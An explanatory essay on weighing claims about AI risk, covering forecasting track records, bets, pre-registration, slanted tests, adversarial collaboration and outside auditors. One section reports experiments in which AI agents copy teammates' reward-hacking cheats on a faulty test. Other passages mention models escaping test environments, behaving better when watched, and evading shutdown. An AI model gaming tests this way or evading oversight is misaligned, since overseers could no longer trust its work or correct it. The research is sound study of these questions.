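The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tested both worriers and sceptics. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

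So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
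| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But fast progress explains all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to the ratios for the individual results.

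Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Experts also expected too much of some other technologies. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

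Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the panel's forecasts with events. Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most members predicted a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

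Company leaders, who have the largest stake, did comparatively well. Todd finds that they were only a little too optimistic about the speed of progress, and that a listener who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. But leaders have advantages over other forecasters, because they see unreleased models and can direct money towards making their predictions come true. Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so fast progress makes him look right, but he also lists his own misses.

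### Worriers and sceptics on the same terms

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made unusually detailed, dated predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario that reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The same group, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a coding benchmark was 74.5% against a predicted 85%. Averaging the predictions would have given a pace of 75%, but the group preferred the less flattering figure because nearly half of them concerned computing power. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

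Outsiders can check these grades. *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose author has no connection with the group, lists evidence for and against each prediction. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, now calls many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August 2026 it was November 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Three months earlier, the speed-up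 from AI that they infer from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But a group that has named several dates can later point to the one that came closest, so a fair record has to include a score for each date. The year in the title of *AI 2027* is also hard to score, because Kokotajlo and colleagues say it was their single most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

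Sceptics about AI progress have a mixed record too. According to Todd, the median forecast in AI Impacts' 2024 survey of researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong, but a single remark selected by Todd doesn't establish Marcus's track record, and he attached no probability to it.

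People who expected little disruption have forecast the economy more accurately. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and that none have appeared. The worried forecasters in Epoch AI's survey overestimated public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

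One current dispute could be scored soon. Lifland and colleagues see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this is unlikely. If his forecast were 10% and theirs 50%, the result would favour theirs by 5 to 1 if such AI arrived by then, and his by 1.8 to 1 if it did not.

### Does skill on capabilities carry over to risk?

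In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But most of those questions didn't concern AI, and the next set won't resolve until 2030. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

An estimate of AI risk has at least two parts, the chance that very powerful AI arrives and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a worrier puts these at 50% and 20%, for an overall risk of 10%, while a sceptic puts them at 10% and 2%, for an overall risk of 0.2%. If powerful AI then arrives, the worrier will have forecast its arrival better. The sceptic should then raise his overall estimate to 2%, while the worrier's rises to 20%. The worrier's success on the first part doesn't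 show which of them is right about the second.

Tadepalli makes a similar objection to the forecasts for 2027. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually doubt that automated research would quickly produce it. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays of that name, has the same gap, because it can grade claims about the past two years but marks the intelligence explosion and superintelligence "pending".

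The company leaders' good record on capabilities is therefore a reason to trust their forecasts of what their next model will be able to do, but it gives little reason to trust what they say about its safety. Sobel's model gives a reason for caution, because a speaker can easily build credibility with accurate benchmark forecasts and later rely on it when making a claim nobody can check.

Organisers have tried to score distant questions by asking forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. This produces a result quickly but rewards people for agreeing with the crowd. Such questions are also easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of one in the LEAP survey after a reader pointed out the mistake.

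### Bets

Someone who agrees to pay $1,000 if an event doesn't happen, in return for $9,000 if it does, shows that he thinks the event has at least about a 10% chance of happening, unless he has another reason to bet. Like a proper scoring rule, a bet penalizes people for stating beliefs they don't hold. Sincere people who are wrong also lose money.

A bet makes a claim more credible only if the stake is large enough to matter to the person making it. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited bets against their *AI 2027* scenario, and a commenter discussing it on the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet up to $10,000 that powerful AI would not come so soon. That sum would matter to most individuals, but not to a founder whose shares would rise by $10 million if the public believed him. He could treat a lost bet as an advertising expense.

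In a bet on extinction, the sceptic can pay the worrier up front, because the worrier couldn't collect after winning. The worrier then repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. Suppose the sceptic pays $1,000 now and the repayment is due in ten years. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to $1,629 in that time. A worrier who sees a 10% chance of extinction within the ten years gains on average if he owes less than $1,629 / 0.9, or $1,810. A sceptic who sees almost no chance gains if he receives more than $1,629. They could agree on a repayment of $1,700.

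But $1,810 amounts to an interest rate of 6.1% a year. A serious disagreement about human extinction changes the rate by only one percentage point, which the sceptic could easily want to cover the risk that the worrier won't pay. Refusing such a bet is therefore almost no evidence of whether the worrier is sincere. The bet is a better test of extreme claims. Someone who sees a 90% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to owe up to $16,290, a rate of 32% a year. If a bank charges less, he should borrow there first, as the commenter pointed out, and then take the bet as well. Even he might refuse if he had no use for extra money now.

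Bets on AI milestones, such as a benchmark score or a date for automated coding, avoid the problems of betting on a global catastrophe because both sides expect to be alive and able to collect. However, they mostly settle disputes about capabilities. A bet on a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage, would provide more evidence about risk, but it would also give one side a small reason to hope for the attack.

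### When a warning was a false alarm

A warning counts as a failed prediction only if it said what would happen and by when. Critics of AI safety often accuse its advocates of crying wolf, because companies keep releasing models and no catastrophe has followed. But the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development made no dated prediction of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said the same year that AI might surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false before 2043. However, a warning that cannot yet be proved false does not yet count in its author's favour either.

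The stated probability matters too. If someone warns of ten independent risks, puts each at 10%, and none occurs, his estimates may all have been right, since they implied a 35% chance of that result. If he had put each risk at 50%, the implied chance would have been about one in a thousand, and listeners should stop trusting his figures.

Precautions make a track record harder to judge. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, little went wrong, and many people now remember a panic over nothing. Suppose the repairs cut the chance of serious failures from 80% to 5%. The probability of no serious failures was then 95% if the danger was real and 100% if it was imaginary, so their absence was almost no evidence against the warning. Someone who credits precautions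 should be able to say what they prevented, ideally by pointing to what happened in places that took none. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 comes closer to a false alarm, because the company withheld the full model as a precaution but released it within the year.

A warning that really was a false alarm should make listeners trust the person who raised it less, but it rarely justifies ignoring him. Suppose a listener thinks a claimant is equally likely to be careful or jumpy. A careful person would raise an alarm in 10% of harmless cases and a jumpy one in 60%, and either would warn of a real danger 90% of the time. His first warning would raise her estimate of a danger from 10% to 22%. If it proves false, she becomes 86% sure that he is jumpy, and his next warning about a similar danger raises her estimate from 10% to only 16%. An independent warning from someone else should count as much as it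 would have before the false alarm.

*The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that society doesn't make this distinction. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's language models was sentient. On this account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the subject stays discredited even as the technology improves. The argument suits its authors, whose book warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, because it explains why people might wrongly dismiss them. But it also follows from a simple selection effect. Among 1,000 researchers, the first to raise an alarm will usually be one of the most easily alarmed, so the first alarm is weak evidence and the 500th is much stronger.

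A track record should include reassurances as well as warnings. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result by 2025 could be wrong once and still be good forecasters, since about one in 40 events given that probability should happen. But if a company says that its test environment is secure, without giving a probability, a single escape proves it wrong.

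## Pre-registration and adversarial collaboration

A forecaster cannot change a published probability once the outcome is known, but a researcher can usually look at the data before deciding which measure to report and how to analyse it. *Pre-registration* removes that freedom, for sincere researchers as well as dishonest ones, by having them publish the hypothesis, the test and the method of analysis before seeing any data. Readers can later compare the study with the plan.

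### How free choices produce findings

Suppose a critic compares a new AI model with an old one on ten independent measures of deception. If the two models are equally honest, and each comparison has a 5% chance of making the new one look worse, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Suppose only one of the ten measures can detect real deception, and it does so 80% of the time. If the critic names that measure in advance, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, which raises a 10% probability of deception to 64%. If he instead reports whichever measure comes out positive, he will have one to report 87% of the time when the model is deceptive and 40% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is then only 2.2, which raises the probability to 19%.

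A reader who knew about all ten comparisons could correct for them by holding each to a stricter standard. If each had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 5% again. But without a published plan, the reader can't know that there were ten comparisons.

A developer, by contrast, usually wants its tests to find no danger. Suppose each of ten independent tests would detect a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the developer names one test in advance and the result is clean, a 10% probability that the danger is real falls to 2.3%. If it instead runs all ten and chooses which to report, it will have at least one clean result 89% of the time even when the danger is real, so reporting one lowers the probability only to 9%.

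Researchers can also choose when to stop collecting data. A researcher who checks for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as he finds it, raises his false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. A plan that fixes the sample size prevents this.

The plan has to be specific, because one that promises only to "assess deception" leaves nearly every choice open. The plan also has to be public. Otherwise a researcher can write ten plans and show readers only the one that worked, which is selective publication again.

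### Honest tests with a slant

Pre-registration does not show whether the planned test is good. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a sender who openly chooses a test and has to publish the result. Their example was a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but it applies equally well to a developer trying to convince a regulator.

Suppose a new model is 30% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves any model that she thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. Out of 1,000 such models, a perfect test would win approval for the 300 safe ones. The developer instead picks a test that every safe model passes and that 3 in 7 unsafe ones also pass. Of the 600 models that pass, 300 are safe, so the regulator is exactly 50% sure that a passing model is safe, and she approves it. The developer wins approval 60% of the time, even though the regulator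 knows how the test works and nobody has lied or hidden a result. No test could win the developer more approvals, because at least half of the approved models must be safe and only 300 are.

The regulator gains nothing from this test. Her 50% threshold implies that she considers approving an unsafe model just as bad as rejecting a safe one. With no test she would reject everything, including 300 safe models, and with the slanted test she approves 300 unsafe ones, so she makes 300 mistakes either way.

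Pre-registration doesn't solve this problem. A pre-registered plan binds the developer to publish the result, and the slanted test is persuasive only because of that commitment. A stricter standard would help. If the law required the regulator to be 90% sure, the developer would have to choose a test that at most 33 of the 700 unsafe models could pass. The regulator could also choose the test herself.

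Critics can slant tests too. If 30% of models are unsafe and the regulator bans any model that she thinks is at least 50% likely to be unsafe, a critic can propose a test that every unsafe model and 3 in 7 safe ones would fail. The regulator would then ban 60% of models. With either kind of claimant, a reader should ask how often an unsafe model would pass the test and how often a safe one would fail it.

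### Pre-registered experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a recent example of pre-registration in AI research. It reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

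The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used for 80% of the agents.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
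| No cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in such a network | 44% |

Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol that fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Vaid also corrected for the number of comparisons within each experiment. These steps address the multiple-testing problem. However, Vaid will release the protocols only when a journal publishes the article, so outsiders cannot yet compare the plans with the results. Vaid planned the pooled analysis after running the experiments, and treats the separate tests as the confirmatory ones.

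The plan fixed how to calculate the results but couldn't fix how to describe them. In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated before they could see any teammate's work, so Vaid writes that cheating "emerges spontaneously". A later experiment traced this mostly to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which was that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it.

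The design also limits what the experiments can show about ordinary work, because every correct solution failed and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, a result that someone looking only for alarming findings might have left out. The experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat can lead some models to copy it, but weak evidence about how often that happens in companies that use agents.

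Researchers have also pre-registered a benchmark of how language models behave as senders of cheap talk.

### Thresholds announced before testing

A developer can pre-register a safety evaluation by announcing, before it tests a model, which results would trigger which safeguards. Frontier developers' safety policies partly do this by tying safeguards to levels of dangerous ability. But if a policy describes a level only in words, the developer can still choose the test that determines whether a model has reached it.

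Even a numerical threshold can be too vague. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will solve 30% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and 66% with three. Unless the policy fixes the number of attempts, the developer can decide whether the model reaches the threshold. The time, money and software tools the developer gives the model can matter just as much. The threshold in OpenAI's policy could not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had no definitive test for whether a model met it.

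Full pre-registration seems to be rare in developers' own evaluations, although nobody appears to have counted. System cards describe tests after the developer has run them, and readers usually have no earlier plan to compare them with. Developers reasonably object to rigid plans, because testers often discover an ability that nobody thought to look for. But a plan can allow unplanned tests, as long as the developer reports which tests it planned and which it added later.

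### When interested parties oppose each other

Someone who would lose from a slanted test has good reason to point out the slant. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when such rivalry protects a listener who takes evidence at face value and doesn't infer bad news from silence.

Suppose there are six reassuring facts about a model and four alarming ones, all of which can be proved. If only the developer speaks, a trusting legislator hears the six reassuring facts and thinks the model is harmless. If a critic speaks too, she also hears the other four. Milgrom and Roberts found that a trusting listener will reach the right decision if, for every wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it.

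This can fail if the parties share a bias. A developer trying to impress investors and a charity that uses fear to raise money might both present only the four alarming facts. It also fails if the critic lacks evidence. If he has no access to the model and knows only one of the alarming facts, the legislator hears six facts on one side and one on the other.

Marco Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that two interested parties can reveal the whole truth even when nobody can check what they say, as long as the listener has more than one question. Suppose a legislature must set rules on AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons. A developer wants weaker rules on cyberattacks than the facts warrant, and a campaigner wants stricter rules on bioweapons than the facts warrant, but each is unbiased about the other subject. If the legislature asks the developer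 only about bioweapons and the campaigner only about cyberattacks, neither gains by lying.

The same idea works for almost any pair of biases. A developer that wanted both sets of rules weaker by the same amount would still divide a fixed amount of regulation honestly between them, so the legislature could rely on it for the division and use the campaigner to learn the rest. The method fails if the campaigner wants both sets of rules stricter by the same amount, because both parties will then be honest about the division but not about the total. Much of the argument over AI risk is like this, with one side wanting less regulation in every area and the other wanting more. The method also requires both parties to know the truth, and a campaigner who has never tested a model may not know how well it hacks.

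Opposed parties may also find more evidence than a neutral investigator would. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole considered people who must be paid to look for evidence, when their pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose it costs $100,000 to look for evidence that a model is more dangerous than it seems, and another $100,000 to look for evidence that it is safer. Each search succeeds 40% of the time. The regulator changes the rules if she sees evidence on one side only, and leaves them alone if she sees evidence on both sides or neither.

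An investigator who earns a bonus when the rules change has a 40% chance of the bonus after one search and a 48% chance after two, because the second search often cancels out the first. If a search costs the investigator $100,000, the bonus has to be $100,000 / 0.08, or $1.25 million, to make the second search worthwhile. That costs the regulator $600,000 on average. If the regulator hires two advocates and pays each one only when the rules change in that advocate's direction, each has a 24% chance of winning. A bonus of about $417,000 is then enough, and the regulator pays $200,000 on average in total. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would persuade a single investigator to do both.

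Advocates still hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the system depends on the other advocate finding it. If both advocates gain from alarm, neither will fund a search for reassuring evidence. If the critic lacks the money to search or the developer refuses access, the regulator will hear only what the developer found.

Rival developers could act as each other's critics. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly let each other test their models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. A competitor has the skill and a good reason to look for faults that the model's owner would rather not find. But both companies want the public to believe that the industry can test itself, so neither gains much by publicising a fault that its own models share.

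### Designing a test with an opponent

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together. They agree on the method, write down what each expects, and say in advance which results would change their minds. A neutral arbiter often settles their disputes.

Suppose a developer says its model tries to escape from a test environment in one run out of 1,000, and a critic says it does so in one out of 100. They could agree to run the model 1,000 times and count four or more attempts as a result in the critic's favour. If the developer is right, the result has a 2% chance of wrongly favouring the critic. If the critic is right, it has a 1% chance of wrongly favouring the developer. Agreeing on the test also gives each side a chance to object to a slanted design. Both could still be wrong if the model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

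For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent more, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their beliefs enough. Most rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 said they would do it again.

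These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because the survey reached only people who had finished or nearly finished a project. Philip Tetlock, who has long promoted adversarial collaboration, also has a stake in the result. Less favourably, taking part made some scholars more sceptical of their own field, as they saw how easily researchers could design experiments to support their own arguments.

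Requiring a test that all sides accept can also produce one that has little bearing on their main claims. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, notes that every theory has to make a prediction about each experiment, so the experiments may end up testing peripheral predictions. AI sceptics and worriers could likewise agree on a benchmark because both have a forecast for it, even if neither side's view of catastrophic risk depends on the score.

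In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help structure a dispute and suggest experiments. This could make collaboration less work, but in a dispute about AI risk, the company that made the model would have a stake in the answer.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had barely changed each other's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worriers were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended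 by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
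| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
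| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Participants argued in an online forum and met an opponent for a video call every two weeks. In the calls, each person summarised the other's views, and the two then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four of them. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if the event happened.

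Little of the change in estimates came from the arguments. Six worriers lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

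Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worriers would be reassured if it didn't. Even so, the groups expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

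Other questions mattered more to one side than to the other. For at least half the people in each group, the most informative question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, a worrier who put the risk at 25% might see a 20% chance of an answer that would lower his estimate to about 6%, while the other answer would raise it to about 30%. The worriers' most informative questions tended to be about progress in making AI follow human aims, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either group.

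The two groups disagreed more about the long run and how to reason about it. They gave similar odds of serious harm over the next thousand years, but the worriers expected most of it before 2100. The worriers also expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals more often than the sceptics did, and doubted that society would respond well. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers began with the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived.

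People can disagree less about what to do than their estimates suggest. Some sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which listed eleven points of agreement.

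The statement, published in *Asterisk*, grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything as well as the best humans, and that the world would not be normal if such AI arrived within a decade. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI follow human values, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require transparency and independent audits. They still disagreed about what would happen once AI automated AI research. *AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected progress to stall for lack of contact with the real world.

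Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than one side's statement, provided the two sides make their mistakes independently. Suppose each side would endorse a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and two independent endorsements have a ratio of 7.1. If the two sides always make the same mistakes, for instance because they have read the same research, the second endorsement adds nothing.

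The two sides shared at least one apparent mistake. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by October 2026, according to Todd's count, it had solved hundreds of important open problems. Their agreement on audits and transparency is safer to rely on, because each side thinks these policies make sense even if the other's forecast is correct.

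Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped test the question that divides the two camps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' results and firmly rejected both.

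The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and warned that this could affect the design and interpretation of the experiments. It also brought in collaborators with other views and surveyed them before the experiments began. Nine of the eleven respondents expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, and seven expected them to cherry-pick results or try analyses until one looked significant. Neither happened to any important extent. The agents turned out to be competent engineers and honest reporters but poor judges of research, and because the forecasts were on record, nobody could claim afterwards to have known this in advance.

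The study falls short of a full adversarial collaboration because nobody specified in advance how much a failure should change anyone's forecast. Some collaborators disagreed with the core team about why the agents had failed. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and one of them belonged to the core team. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI might accelerate research without doing this kind of open-ended work. They published their reviews and most of their records, and invited opponents to collaborate on the next round. That round will need newer models, since companies have replaced the ones the team tested.

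### Why views moved so little

One could conclude from the Forecasting Research Institute's project that adversarial collaboration doesn't work. If the participants had started from the same assumptions and reasoned perfectly, they should have moved close together after learning each other's estimates and reasons. But at the end, a sceptic at 0.12% would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worriers' 20%.

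Loyalty may explain some of this. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think that result more likely reflects trust in the peers' reasoning than pressure to conform, but they could not separate the two. They also gave participants aliases, so readers cannot check what any participant stood to gain.

The design makes the lack of change in the sceptics' estimates more informative than the lack of change in the worriers'. The sceptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project, read essays recommended by the other side, and could question AI risk experts in three special sessions. If they had been doubtful mainly because they didn't know the arguments, their estimates should have risen noticeably.

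But the participants had only arguments to exchange, and most had probably heard the main ones before. The project produced questions that would be answered by 2030, so there was little reason to expect the answers to change minds within eight weeks. The project did fairly well at working out what the dispute depends on. It found that many popular arguments about benchmarks and jobs would do little to settle the dispute, and that evidence of AI evading human control would matter to both sides.

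It may be possible to map such disagreements with less effort. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to analyse what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and traced the dispute mainly to different forecasts and ideas about cause and effect, and less to different moral values. But podcast guests don't normally say in advance how far a particular result would change their estimates, so listeners can't tell later whether the guests have ignored evidence against them.

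The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the crux about dangerous abilities but does not settle it, because that crux also includes whether an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Forecasters do seem to respond to events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups in its later panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. That outcome is much milder than extinction, so a sceptic could accept the forecast and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe well below 1%.

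## Outside auditors, government confirmation and cryptographic proof

Opponents who agree on a test for an AI model still need someone to run it, and usually only the developer has full access to the model. An outside checker, such as an auditor or a government laboratory, can run the test and report the result. A listener then relies less on the developer's honesty and more on the checker's, so she has to ask what the checker stands to gain.

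Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A competent, independent auditor would pass 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass would lower their estimate to 1.2%. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that the developer can get a pass from this auditor whatever the test finds, a pass lowers their estimate only to 3.6%. With a perfect test but the same doubt about the auditor, a pass would lower it to 2.7%, so knowing that the auditor was independent would help them more than a perfect test.

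### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much an auditor's independence matters. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, with readings clustered just below the limit. Independent teams took their own measurements and found that 59% exceeded it.

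The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys and drains, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

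The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They probably reinforced one another. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from a client and will keep the work for five years if it reports no problems. Honestly reporting a problem then costs the auditor $1 million. If inspectors re-check one report in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $5 million to deter it. Under random assignment, the client can't reward the auditor with more work, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

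Central payment may also reduce sincere bias. In the experiment described earlier, merely reading that the company under audit had hired them made professional auditors more lenient.

AI is harder to audit than chimney emissions. Gujarat's emissions limits are numerical, and a second engineer can repeat a measurement. An AI auditor often has to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and a second auditor might honestly disagree. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model.

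### Evaluators inside the companies

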